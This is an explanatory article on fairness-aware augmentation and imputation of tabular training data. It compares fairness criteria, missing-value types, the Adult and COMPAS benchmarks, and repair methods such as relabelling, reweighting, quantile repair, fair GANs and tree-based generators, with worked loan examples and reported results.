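# Fairness-aware data augmentation and imputation

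## Unequal data, fairness criteria and missing values

Fairness-aware data augmentation and imputation are methods for changing a table of records before training a predictive model on it, so that the model's decisions are more even across groups of people. Augmentation adds synthetic records, which are generated by an algorithm and describe no real person. Imputation fills gaps in real records with estimated values. Both belong to algorithmic fairness, the branch of machine learning that studies how automated decisions differ between groups defined by a protected attribute, such as sex or race. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use predictive models, and the records used to train them are often uneven. A group may have few records, few favourable outcomes or many missing values.

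### How a model learns from past decisions

A lender might have a table of 1,000 past loan applications. Each row lists one applicant's features, such as income, debts and years in work, followed by a label. The label is 1 if the lender approved the loan, which is the positive outcome, and 0 if it refused.

| | Approved | Refused | Total | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 300 | 300 | 600 | 50% |
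| Women | 100 | 300 | 400 | 25% |
| All | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 40% |

The approval rates differ by 0.25, which is the parity gap in these records. All records that share a group and an outcome form a cell. The smallest of the four cells holds the 100 approved women.

A learning algorithm fits a rule that gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the chance of approval. It adjusts the rule to minimize the average error between scores and labels over all 1,000 rows. A cut-off, commonly 0.5, then converts a new applicant's score into a decision. Every row counts equally in the average, so men's rows carry 60% of the weight. A model that reproduces the labels accurately also reproduces the gap of 0.25. Deleting the sex column does little to prevent this because, as Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) pointed out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, other features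 are often enough to predict sex.

Uneven data can do more than pass on an old gap. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, worked out how imbalance lowers one group's true positive rate, the share of its positive cases that the model finds, even when the same rule applies to everyone. Their analysis starts from the log-odds of approval for an applicant with features x, where Y is the label:

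log [P(Y = 1 | x) / P(Y = 0 | x)] = log [P(Y = 1) / P(Y = 0)] + log [p(x | Y = 1) / p(x | Y = 0)]

The left-hand side is positive when approval is more likely than refusal. The right-hand side contains the overall odds of approval and a measure of how typical the features are of approved rather than refused applicants. A shortage of approved women can lower this sum. Suppose 20 women share a profile and the lender approved 8 of them. Their estimated chance of approval is 40%, below the cut-off, so the model refuses all 20, including the 8. To bring women to the men's approval rate, the table would need three times as many approved women. If the added women had the same mix of features, 24 of 36 women with this profile would have the label 1, and the model would approve them. In Ma and colleagues' formula, adding these women raises the log-odds by log(1 + (OR − 1)ω(x)). OR is the men's odds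 of approval divided by the women's, which is 3 for this lender, and ω(x) is the share of women among approved applicants with features x.

The relative size of groups also matters, because a model without a column for sex gives a man and a woman with the same features the same score, and that score is closer to the pattern in the larger group. If career breaks were associated with refusal among men but not among women, a model trained mostly on men would give lower scores to everyone with a career break. Ma and colleagues proved that the resulting gap in true positive rates grows at least linearly as the larger group's share rises above one half. The proof assumes that, just below the cut-off, members of the smaller group are more likely to have a positive label than members of the larger group with the same features. Where the reverse holds, extra records from the smaller group lower the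 scores. More data therefore may not narrow the gap, and Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found in *Retiring Adult*, using large US census samples, that bigger datasets did not necessarily reduce disparities.

### Four fairness criteria

To say whether a model is fair, researchers compare its predictions across groups. Write A for the group, Y for the recorded label and Ŷ for the model's prediction. Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions in each group:

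P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman)

The difference between the two sides is the demographic parity gap. The formula does not include the label Y, so the gap depends on the shares of men and women who get loans, not on which men and women get them. Hardt and colleagues objected that a lender could satisfy parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, which can happen without malice when there is little training data on one group. They added that parity rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the true outcome is more common in one group.

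Their alternative, equal opportunity, compares only people with the positive label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman, Y = 1)

If a model approves 240 of the 300 approved men and 60 of the 100 approved women, the true positive rates are 0.8 and 0.6 and the equal opportunity gap is 0.2. The criterion places no demand on how the model treats people with the label 0. Equalised odds adds that demand by requiring the equality for both values of the label:

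P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Neither formula depends on how the labels came about. Hardt and colleagues had in mind a label such as repayment, where Y = 1 means that the borrower repaid the loan. In the lender's table, however, Y is the lender's own past decision. If its staff wrongly refused creditworthy women, a model that repeats those refusals can still satisfy equalised odds.

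Conditional fairness allows a difference between groups when a characteristic that people judge legitimate accounts for it. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) describes a version for courts, in which judges detain equal proportions of Black and white defendants among those with the same number of prior convictions. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness*, gave the general form, with F for the admissible attributes:

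P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man, F = f) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman, F = f), for every value f

They measure violations by averaging the absolute difference at each value f, weighted by how common that value is. They motivate this with graduate admission at Berkeley, where men had the higher admission rate overall, but this changed once analysts accounted for the departments people had applied to. The lender's figures could have the same structure. Suppose the lender approved 70% of applicants with high incomes and 10% of those with low incomes, regardless of sex, and that 400 of the 600 men but only 100 of the 400 women had high incomes. That gives 280 + 20 = 300 approved men and 70 + 30 = 100 approved women, so the parity gap is 0.25 and the conditional gap is zero.

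The calculation does not consider why women have lower incomes, and its result depends heavily on who picks the admissible attributes. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey, warns that a decision maker can manipulate the criterion through this choice and recommends leaving it to domain experts or law officers. The criterion reduces to demographic parity when there is no admissible attribute, and becomes equalised odds when F is the label itself. Some papers use the same name for a causal criterion. *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* (2026) uses conditional fairness to mean removing the influence of the protected attribute on the outcome except where it runs through an admissible attribute.

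When base rates differ (the positive label is more common in one group), these criteria generally cannot all hold. Suppose the lender's model satisfies equalised odds, with true positive rate t and false positive rate f (the share of refused applicants whom the model approves) in both groups. It then approves 0.5t + 0.5f of the men and 0.25t + 0.75f of the women, a difference of 0.25(t − f). Demographic parity therefore requires t = f, but then applicants with label 1 are no more likely to get a loan than those with label 0, which makes the model useless. For base rates p and q the difference is (p − q)(t − f), so a useful model can satisfy both criteria only when p = q.

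Equal opportunity alone is less restrictive. A model that copies the men's labels and approves all 100 approved women reaches parity if it also approves 100 of the 300 women whom the lender refused. Whether those 100 approvals correct old mistakes or add new ones depends on whether the refusals were right, which no fairness formula can determine. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports similar trade-offs in experiments on four standard datasets, where existing interventions moved unfairness from one measure to another without improving all of them, while better accuracy reduced total unfairness.

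Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds depend only on the joint frequencies of group, label and prediction. Hardt and colleagues proved that two situations with different causes can produce identical frequencies, so none of these criteria can distinguish them, even if most people would call one fair and the other unfair.

### Missing values as a source of imbalance

The lender's table has fewer women than men and a lower approval rate for women. Missing values are a separate source of imbalance that the row counts do not show. Suppose the income field is blank for 60 men (10%) and 100 women (25%), and an analyst deletes every incomplete row. The table shrinks to 540 men and 300 women, and women's share falls from 40% to 36%. If 60 of the 100 deleted women had been approved, only 40 approvals remain among the other 300, and the women's approval rate drops from 25% to 13%.

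Such patterns occur in real surveys. In a US study of high school students, the parents' questionnaire generally had 6–7% more missing values for under-represented minority students than for White and Asian students (Jeong, Wang and Calmon, 2022, *Fairness without Imputation*). The excess was 15% for questions about a second caregiver, because more of the minority children lived with a single parent. People also withhold answers when they expect a truthful one to count against them (Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues, 2019, *Fairness and Missing Values*).

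Statisticians sort missingness, the pattern of which values are absent, into three types according to what the pattern depends on:

- Values are missing completely at random (MCAR) when the chance of a gap is unrelated to any feature of the person. A scanner fault that wipes the income field on random forms is an example.
- Values are missing at random (MAR) when the chance of a gap depends only on information that the table does contain. This would be so if loan officers asked women for their income less often than men, regardless of how much they earned, and always recorded the applicant's sex.
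- Values are missing not at random (MNAR) in all other cases, typically because the chance of a gap depends on the absent value itself. Applicants with low incomes who leave the income field blank produce this type.

The distinction matters because many imputation methods estimate a missing value from the observed ones, which works well only if people with gaps resemble otherwise similar people without them. Analysts can test for MCAR but not whether values are MAR or MNAR, because that would require the missing values themselves. Jeong and colleagues proved that gaps can be completely random within each group but not in the population as a whole, and that they can also be completely random in the population but not within each group. The lender's data would be an example of the first case if 10% of men and 25% of women had blanks purely by chance, because knowing an applicant's sex would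 then help to predict a gap.

### Repairing data, training or decisions

Augmentation and imputation repair the data, as do reweighting, which gives existing records more or less influence in training, and relabelling, which changes recorded outcomes. A developer can instead leave the data unchanged and modify the training. Xu and colleagues, for example, add a penalty for unfairness to the prediction error, and a number λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. A third option is to change only the decisions. Hardt and colleagues take the scores of a finished model and apply threshold adjustment, which uses a different cut-off for each group. This avoids retraining but requires the lender to know and use each applicant's group when making a decision.

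Changing the training is the most popular of the three approaches. Among 341 publications in the survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), 212 changed the training, 123 the data and 56 the outputs, and 70 covered more than one kind of change. A practical advantage of repairing the data is that an organisation can give the altered table to others, who can then train any model on it.

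### The Adult and COMPAS datasets

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from two tabular datasets, Adult and COMPAS. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) surveyed 558 articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and found Adult in 118 of them and COMPAS in 81. The next most common dataset appeared in 35. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a benchmark of fairness methods on synthetic data, still includes both Adult and COMPAS.

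Adult holds 48,842 records from a US Census Bureau survey of March 1994. The task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, which Fabris and colleagues call contrived, since few real decisions need such a prediction. The threshold is a more serious problem. According to Ding and colleagues, $50,000 stood at the 76th percentile of individual incomes, but at the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Few women therefore have the positive label, so a model that predicts 0 for them is usually right. A standard logistic regression reached 92.7% accuracy for women against 85% overall, although models often do worse on disadvantaged groups. When Ding and colleagues moved the threshold, the fairness gaps and the effect of the remedies changed, and achieving parity reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. A remedy that reduces accuracy only slightly on Adult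 may therefore reduce it much more elsewhere. Ding and colleagues built larger replacements from newer census data, including an income task with 1.66 million records for 2018.

The COMPAS dataset is named after a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compiled the data in 2016 from public records on defendants whom Broward County, Florida, had scored in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica concluded that the scores were biased against Black defendants, and the tool's maker, Northpointe, defended them using different measures. The positive outcome in this dataset is reoffending within two years, so a positive prediction is unfavourable to the defendant. The label records a new arrest, and arrests depend on where and whom the police patrol. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, add that nobody can observe whether a detained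 person would have reoffended, and that officers' records of race are inconsistent. They consider the data a poor fit for benchmarking, because a model that satisfies equal opportunity on these labels may still treat people unequally when judged by the crimes they actually commit.

ProPublica's COMPAS file also contains a processing error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica kept people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had reoffended. The 998 extra reoffenders raise the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. False positive and false negative rates hardly change, so equal opportunity figures are less affected than measures that depend on base rates.

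Adult and COMPAS are both poorly suited to research on missing values. About 7.4% of the rows in Adult have gaps, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues showed that these are not MCAR. The difference between men and women in the share of high earners was 0.112 among incomplete rows and 0.199 among complete ones. Dropping the incomplete rows, as common fairness software does, therefore makes the data slightly more unequal than the full table, where the difference is 0.195. Estimates of missingness in COMPAS vary, presumably because researchers keep different columns. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues counted gaps in 4.4% of rows, Fabris and colleagues give a figure of 80%, and *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* (2023) treats the dataset as complete. Two results on COMPAS may also describe different samples, since *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) lists a two-year version with 6,172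 rows, *Where to Intervene?* uses 5,050 defendants, and *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* uses 4,206. Because the two datasets have so few natural gaps to study, *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* deletes values artificially to imitate each type of missingness, so its tests on them reflect patterns the researchers chose.

### Rival aims for a repair

Researchers disagree about what a repair should achieve. Some want the data themselves to show demographic parity, so that a model has no gap between groups to learn. Others accept differences that arise through admissible attributes and remove only the pathways they consider unfair. Those who see scarcity as the main problem add synthetic records to balance the cells. Researchers who study missing values want analysts to account for groups when they fill gaps or train models without filling them. Opponents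 of all these repairs would leave the data unchanged and make any correction in training or in the decisions.

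## Making the data themselves show parity

One reason to build demographic parity into the data is that the records may reflect past discrimination. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe an employment bureau that wants to partly automate how it matches candidates to jobs. Its records count a match as successful if a company hired the candidate, but companies systematically favoured white men for senior posts. The bureau needs to learn how employers value a profile apart from sex and race, which these labels only partly represent. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, add that a loss of accuracy may be desirable if that accuracy came from past discrimination.

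A legal argument for parity applies even when the labels are correct. Men have more road accidents than women, yet the European Court of Justice ruled in March 2011 that, from December 2012, insurers could no longer charge women less. Kamiran and Calders also discuss a bank that uses ethnicity as a stand-in for whether relatives would help a borrower who lost their job, which the bank cannot observe. This would make the bank's predictions more accurate, but it would still be illegal.

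The case for repairing data is stronger when the data will be published. A lender that corrects its own decisions protects only its own applicants, but a table that it shares may reach users who have never thought about fairness. Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, chose to repair data partly for this reason. Tiwald, Ebert and Soukup (2021), in *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data*, want algorithms to learn from "the worlds that we strive to live in" instead of historic ones. Repairing a table once would protect the applicants of every later user if parity in the table carried over to decisions about real applicants, which needs separate evidence.

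### Changing labels or weights

Kamiran and Calders call relabelling "massaging". The lender from the previous section approved 40% of all applicants, so parity at that rate requires 240 approved men and 160 approved women. Relabelling therefore promotes 60 refused women to label 1 and demotes 60 approved men to label 0. Each pair of changes raises the women's approval rate by 1/400 and lowers the men's by 1/600. This narrows the gap by 1/240, so 60 pairs remove the gap of 0.25. The total number of approvals remains 400.

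The method chooses the 120 people using a model that scores everyone's chance of approval. It promotes the refused women with the highest scores and demotes the approved men with the lowest, because these borderline cases conflict least with the rest of the table. The features do not change, so every proxy for sex remains. The scores also come from a model of the lender's past decisions, so the promoted women are those who most resemble people the lender tended to approve. A creditworthy woman whose career break always counted against her is likely to remain refused.

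Reweighting leaves the labels alone and gives every record in a cell the weight

w(a, y) = P(A = a) P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

The numerator is the share of the table the cell would have if group and outcome were independent, and the denominator is its actual share.

| Cell | Records | Share if independent | Actual share | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved men | 300 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 240 |
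| Refused men | 300 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 360 |
| Approved women | 100 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 160 |
| Refused women | 300 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 240 |

The weighted approval rate is now 40% in both groups, and the group sizes are still 600 and 400. An approved woman counts twice as much as an approved man. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, includes this method. In a published table, the weights are an extra column, and a user whose software ignores that column trains a model on data with the original gap.

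For algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders reach the same cell sizes by copying and deleting records. The lender's table would gain copies of 60 approved women and 60 refused men and lose 60 approved men and 60 refused women. These records can be chosen at random or, in a variant called preferential sampling, by favouring borderline cases. In their experiments on unmodified test data, relabelling and preferential sampling were especially effective at reducing discrimination with little loss of accuracy.

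### Moving the features of both groups together

Feldman and colleagues leave the labels alone and instead change the features so that a model cannot tell the groups apart. They start from a US legal guideline, the 80% rule, under which a selection process is suspect if one group's selection rate is at most 80% of another's. The lender's ratio is 25/50, or 0.5.

Their theorem connects this rule to how well anyone can guess a person's group. Suppose someone guesses "man" for each approved applicant and "woman" for each refused one. The guess is wrong for 50% of the men and 25% of the women, a balanced error rate (the average of the two) of 0.375. Feldman and colleagues proved that if a decision rule selects a share β of the disadvantaged group and violates the 80% rule, the group is predictable with a balanced error of at most

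1/2 − β/8

For the lender, β is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.469, well above 0.375. By the same theorem, if no algorithm can guess the group from the features with an error as low as the threshold, no decision rule that uses those features and selects that share can violate the 80% rule. This guarantee covers any outcome, including ones the publisher did not foresee, such as hiring decisions by a model built from a loan table, whereas relabelling protects only the label it changed.

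To make groups unpredictable, the repair gives people with the same rank in their own group the same value. Let Fₐ(x) be the rank of value x within group a, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and let Qₐ(u) be the value at rank u in that group. The repaired value is

x′ = M(Fₐ(x)), where M(u) is the median of the groups' values Qₐ(u)

Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with invented test scores. Women's scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. After the repair, both groups have a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man who scored 500 and a woman who scored 750 were both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so the repair gives both a score of 625.

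This is a form of optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. Movement is measured here by the earth mover's distance, the average distance that values must travel. Feldman and colleagues proved that the median distribution minimises the sum of these distances from all groups. A partial repair moves each value x only a fraction λ of the way to its fully repaired value x′, giving (1 − λ)x + λx′.

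The repair preserves the order of people within each group. It also weakens proxies directly, since women's and men's incomes would have the same distribution afterwards. The labels still show approval rates of 50% and 25%, but a model without the group column can no longer link that difference to any repaired feature. Because the method treats each column separately, a combination of repaired columns could still reveal a person's sex, for example if income and years in work rose together among men but not among women. The method also requires ordered values, so Feldman and colleagues removed unordered categories from their data.

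The loss of accuracy varied greatly between datasets. On Adult, full repair by sex lowered utility, measured as one minus the balanced error in predicting the label, from about 74% to 72%. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan records, full repair by age lowered it from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Repairing Adult for sex and race together lowered utility only slightly more than whichever of the two separate repairs lowered it most.

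Feldman and colleagues raise a legal difficulty with such repairs. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court found that setting aside the results of a firefighter promotion exam because of their unequal effect on racial groups discriminated against the majority. A repair that adds points to men's scores and subtracts them from women's also treats people according to their group, and Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that any remedy has to address this circularity.

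### Parity with a limit on distortion

Calmon and colleagues pose the repair as an optimisation problem, which gives the clearest statement of parity without undue distortion. They look for a randomised rule that takes a person's group A, features X and label Y and produces new features X′ and a new label Y′. The group stays the same. The rule should keep the table as a whole close to the original:

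minimise Δ(P(X′, Y′), P(X, Y))

Here Δ measures the difference between two distributions. The rule has to satisfy a limit on discrimination for every group a and label y:

|P(Y′ = y | A = a) / P_T(y) − 1| ≤ ε

It also has to satisfy a limit on distortion for every combination of group, features and label:

E[δ((x, y), (X′, Y′)) | A = a, X = x, Y = y] ≤ c

P_T is a target distribution for the label, and δ is the penalty for changing one record into another. With a target of 40% approvals and ε = 0.1, the lender's approval rates would have to lie between 36% and 44% in both groups. Another version compares the groups directly and needs no target. Calmon and colleagues also describe a version, which they leave to future work, that applies the limit within segments of the population, such as people with the same education. This version comes close to conditional fairness.

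The limit on distortion is essential because without it, the rule could replace each applicant's record with one drawn at random from the whole table. This would fully satisfy both objectives, since the overall distribution would not change and the approval rates would be equal, but the new records would have nothing to do with the applicants. An average limit over all records would not be enough, because it would permit extreme changes to the records of a few people with rare combinations of features.

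The two limits can conflict. Suppose changing a lender's label counts as a distortion of 1 and c is 0.1, so that at most 10% of any kind of applicant may receive a new label. Then at most 30 of the 300 refused women can become approved, which raises the women's rate to 32.5%, short of the required 36%. The problem has no solution, and the publisher must accept either more distortion or a larger gap. When a solution exists, standard solvers find the best one for common choices of Δ, because the problem is convex and any local optimum is therefore the best overall.

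Calmon and colleagues applied the method to about 5,000 COMPAS records, with race and sex as protected attributes. They set very high costs for changing a label from "did not reoffend" to "reoffended", and for moving a person by more than one category of age or prior crimes. With ε = 0.1 and c = 0.5 the reoffending rates changed as follows:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
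| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| Black women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

Almost all the changes were to men's records. For young Black men who had reoffended, the most common change was a new label, followed by a move from the under-25 age group to the 25–45 group. The table implies that roughly a third of the Black men recorded as reoffenders lost that label. Removing those labels corrects the data if unequal policing produced the arrests behind them, but otherwise hides real offences. When Calmon and colleagues halved the distortion budget to 0.25, no solution existed below an ε of about 0.2.

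In the Adult dataset, the repair raised the share of high earners most among educated older women and among younger women with eight years of education. The conference version of the paper, *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, reports large reductions in discrimination with a small loss of accuracy.

*BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, points out that this guarantee covers the dataset and not the predictions of a model trained on it. Calmon and colleagues worked out when it extends to the model. A model that knows the group and accurately learns the repaired probabilities gives group a the average score

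Σ P(Y′ = 1 | x′, a) P(x′ | a) = P(Y′ = 1 | a)

where the sum runs over all repaired features x′. These averages are the repaired label rates, which the method has already brought together. If the law forbids the use of the group, the first term becomes P(Y′ = 1 | x′), and the sum generally no longer equals the repaired rate. Adding a constraint to fix this makes the problem non-convex and harder to solve.

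New applicants also need repaired features before the model can score them, so a user needs the repair rule and each applicant's group as well as the published table. Someone who downloads only the table has neither, which weakens the argument from publication.

### Generators with a parity objective

A generator produces new rows instead of editing one row per person, which also appeals to publishers who worry about privacy. Many fair generators are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which have two neural networks: one turns random numbers into synthetic records, and the other, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Training alternates between the two, and the synthetic records become more realistic as the discriminator makes more errors.

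FairGAN (2018) has two discriminators, which Sarmin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Fair Synthetic Tabular Data*, describe as one for realism and one for demographic parity. The second predicts a synthetic record's group from its features and label, and training rewards the generator when that prediction is wrong. Because the prediction uses the features as well as the label, training also discourages proxies for the group, as Feldman and colleagues' repair does.

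Later methods replaced the second discriminator with a penalty on the parity gap in the synthetic table:

loss = error in realism + λ |P(Y′ = 1 | A = man) − P(Y′ = 1 | A = woman)|

A larger λ gives more weight to parity. TabFairGAN (2022) trains for realism first and adds the penalty in a second phase. Tiwald and colleagues added a similar term to a generator from the synthetic data company MOSTLY AI and generated 50 synthetic versions of the Adult dataset. In the original data, about 10% of women and 30% of men were high earners, a ratio of 0.33. In the synthetic data, the shares were about 22% and 25%, a ratio of 0.88. The overall proportions of women and of high earners stayed the same, as did the correlations between pairs of columns, except the one between sex and income.

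To test the effect on proxies, Tiwald and colleagues added an artificial column to the Adult dataset that was 1 for 90% of women and 10% of men. In the synthetic data, the column was still strongly correlated with sex, but its correlation with income fell sharply. A penalty on the label gap therefore weakens the link between the proxy and the outcome, so a model gains less by using the proxy, but it does not hide a person's sex.

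Logistic regressions trained on the synthetic data and tested on real records gave men and women similar scores. Accuracy fell only from 85.5% to 84.1%, but the F1 score, which combines the share of high earners found with the share of high-earner predictions that are correct, fell from 67.0% to 59.8%. Accuracy understates the loss because most people in Adult are low earners.

A penalty for sex and another for race can still leave a large gap for a combination of the two, such as Black women. Tiwald and colleagues therefore applied the penalty to all four combinations of sex and race, and the groups' shares of high earners became much closer, though not equal. A publisher has to choose these groups in advance, and the penalty doesn't cover other groups that users may care about.

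Sarmin and colleagues combined the parity penalty with a privacy penalty in a generator called PF-WGAN. The privacy penalty discourages synthetic records that lie closer to a real person than that person's nearest real neighbour. On four datasets, they compared PF-WGAN with a plain GAN, TabFairGAN and a privacy-focused generator, ADS-GAN. PF-WGAN had the smallest parity gap on three of the four. It protected privacy better than the plain GAN and TabFairGAN but less well than ADS-GAN, which was considerably less accurate.

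### Equalising outcome probabilities at sampling time

Equal label rates in a table can lead to very unequal predictions. Suppose every woman in a repaired loan table has a 40% chance of approval, while 240 of the 600 men have a 90% chance and the other 360 have a chance of 1 in 15. The expected approval rate is 40% in both groups. A model that learns these probabilities exactly and applies a cut-off of 0.5 approves 240 men and no women. Krchova, Platzer and Tiwald (2023), in *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data*, call such tables "naively fair" and give the example of a publisher who resamples favourable records from the disadvantaged group.

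They aim for a stricter criterion, strong demographic parity, which requires equal rates at every cut-off t for a model's score S:

P(S ≥ t | A = man) = P(S ≥ t | A = woman), for every t

This means that the whole distribution of scores has to match. Their method works on a generator that learned from the real data without any fairness term:

1. Generate synthetic people with all their features, and estimate each one's probability p of a positive label.
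2. Compare 100 evenly spaced quantiles of p among women with the same quantiles among men, and fit a linear function f that maps the women's values to the men's.
3. Replace each woman's probability with λf(p) + (1 − λ)p, where λ sets the strength of the correction.
4. Draw each person's label using the resulting probability.

The method does not require a new generator when λ or the protected attribute changes, whereas a penalty in the loss does. It also needs no causal graph, unlike DECAF, a generator that removes selected causal links.

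The features stay the same, including every proxy for sex, but synthetic women receive more positive labels. A model trained on the table therefore learns to give higher scores to profiles that are common among women, using the same proxies that would otherwise have led it to score them lower.

Krchova and colleagues tested this on Adult and on a Dutch census dataset of 60,420 people, where the task is to predict whether someone has a prestigious occupation. They trained four types of model on synthetic data and evaluated them on real held-out records. One of the four, LightGBM, combines many decision trees, and its results are typical. The gap is an average over 101 cut-offs.

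| Training data | Adult: gap | Adult: AUC | Dutch census: gap | Dutch census: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.197 | 0.927 | 0.288 | 0.914 |
| Synthetic, λ = 0 | 0.198 | 0.920 | 0.291 | 0.911 |
| Synthetic, λ = 0.5 | 0.092 | 0.910 | 0.140 | 0.901 |
| Synthetic, λ = 1 | 0.015 | 0.889 | 0.019 | 0.864 |

Uncorrected synthetic data reproduced the original gap almost exactly, so the improvement came from the correction. Compared with uncorrected synthetic data, halving the gap lowered AUC by about one point, and removing nearly all of it lowered AUC by three to five points. Krchova and colleagues state that such results require the generator to reproduce the real distribution well and the later model to predict the label about as well as the generator does. A weak model trained on the same table may therefore show a larger gap.

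Their correction also shows that requiring parity doesn't settle what rate the groups should share. It raises women's probabilities to match men's, so on Adult the women's share of high earners approaches the men's 30%. Tiwald and colleagues kept the overall share constant, which reduced the men's share to 25%. For the lender, raising women's rate to men's would mean approving 100 more women, while keeping the overall rate constant would mean approving 60 more women and 60 fewer men. If the lender treated men correctly and women unfairly, raising women's rate is the better correction, because keeping the overall rate constant denies loans to 60 men who deserved them. Calmon and colleagues used the overall rate as their target on Adult, but warned that it could perpetuate bias and called the choice of a fairer target largely an open question.

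### Decision trees with adjusted leaves

*TABFAIRGDT* (Panagiotou, Ronval and colleagues, 2025) replaces neural networks with decision trees, which use a series of yes-or-no questions to split records into small sets called leaves. It builds a synthetic table one column at a time, drawing the first column at random from the real values. For each later column, it fits a tree on the real data to predict that column from the earlier ones, sends each synthetic record through the tree, and draws a value from the real records in the leaf where that record lands. It generates the protected attribute after all the other features, and the label last.

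The repair affects only the label. For each leaf of the final tree, the algorithm calculates how much the parity gap would narrow and how much accuracy would fall if the leaf's prediction were reversed. It then selects the leaves with the best ratio of fairness gained to accuracy lost, until the estimated gap reaches zero. In each selected leaf, the probability p of a positive label becomes

p′ = (1 − λ)p + λ(1 − p)

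A leaf with an 80% approval rate therefore falls to 62% at λ = 0.3 and 20% at λ = 1. Both sexes in a leaf are treated the same, so a man whose profile is common among women also benefits, whereas Krchova and colleagues adjust only women's probabilities. The relationships between features don't change, including those that reveal sex.

Panagiotou and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, including income data for Utah and Alabama from the census collection that Ding and colleagues built to replace Adult. The protected attribute was sex in every dataset except Bank Marketing, where it was marital status and the task was to predict whether a customer makes a deposit. They trained LightGBM on synthetic data at the strongest fairness setting and tested it on real records. The most competitive baseline was TabularARGN, a commercial neural generator from MOSTLY AI that also corrects the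 label at sampling time. Each entry below gives the demographic parity gap, then the AUC.

| Dataset | Real data | TabFairGDT | TabularARGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.178 / 0.926 | 0.078 / 0.906 | 0.071 / 0.901 |
| Dutch census | 0.188 / 0.896 | 0.062 / 0.873 | 0.144 / 0.887 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.038 / 0.931 | 0.025 / 0.919 | 0.019 / 0.911 |
| KDD Census | 0.046 / 0.948 | 0.020 / 0.935 | 0.035 / 0.934 |
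| Utah | 0.196 / 0.889 | 0.128 / 0.870 | 0.136 / 0.874 |
| Alabama | 0.111 / 0.857 | 0.066 / 0.844 | 0.038 / 0.838 |

TabFairGDT narrowed the gap by 48% on average and lowered AUC by 1.9%. It did not clearly beat TabularARGN, which had the smaller gap on three of the six datasets and, by the figures in the table, narrowed the gap by about 42% on average with the same reduction in AUC. TabFairGDT did better on the Dutch census, which contains only categorical features. It also took about one second for 10,000 records with ten features, compared with 11 seconds for TabularARGN.

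The other baselines were less reliable. TabFairGAN increased the gap on Bank Marketing and on KDD Census, where it rose from 0.046 to 0.181. LightGBM did no better than chance (an AUC of 0.5) when trained on Dutch census data produced by CuTS, a neural generator with a customisable objective. PreFair, which combines privacy with causal constraints, narrowed the gap by 67% on the datasets where it worked, but AUC fell by 16%. FSMOTE, which augments small cells, lowered AUC by only 0.5% but increased the gap on Adult, Bank Marketing and KDD Census.

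Even at full strength, TabFairGDT left about half of the gap. Its estimate of zero applies to the predictions of its own tree, but the table contains labels drawn from probabilities, and LightGBM learns its own rule from them. TabularARGN also left a much larger gap on the Dutch census than Krchova and colleagues, who reported a near-zero gap after a similar correction on the same data. The two tests measured the gap differently and started from different gaps on real data (0.188 and about 0.29), so they do not show which result a new user should expect.

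The trees preserved the structure of the data well. A classifier that Panagiotou and colleagues trained to distinguish synthetic from real records reached an AUC of 0.54 for TabFairGDT, close to guessing, compared with 0.60 for TabularARGN and 0.83 for TabFairGAN. In the real Adult data, no man has the relationship "wife" and no woman has "husband". All four neural baselines generated records with these combinations, while TabFairGDT and FSMOTE did not. Panagiotou and colleagues suggest that impossible combinations can even improve fairness figures, because they make it harder for a model to identify a person's group.

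### Diffusion models and language models

Diffusion models learn to remove noise added to real records and can then produce new records from pure noise. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (Nagesh, Bagheri and Rahmani, 2026) uses one in a two-stage generator, with no fairness penalty in either stage. In the first stage, a network learns to compress each record into eight codes from a list of 1,024 and to reconstruct the record from them. In the second, a diffusion model refines the reconstruction, given the person's group. To generate a record, the method draws a group at random, with each group equally likely, picks random codes, turns them into a rough record and refines it in 50 steps.

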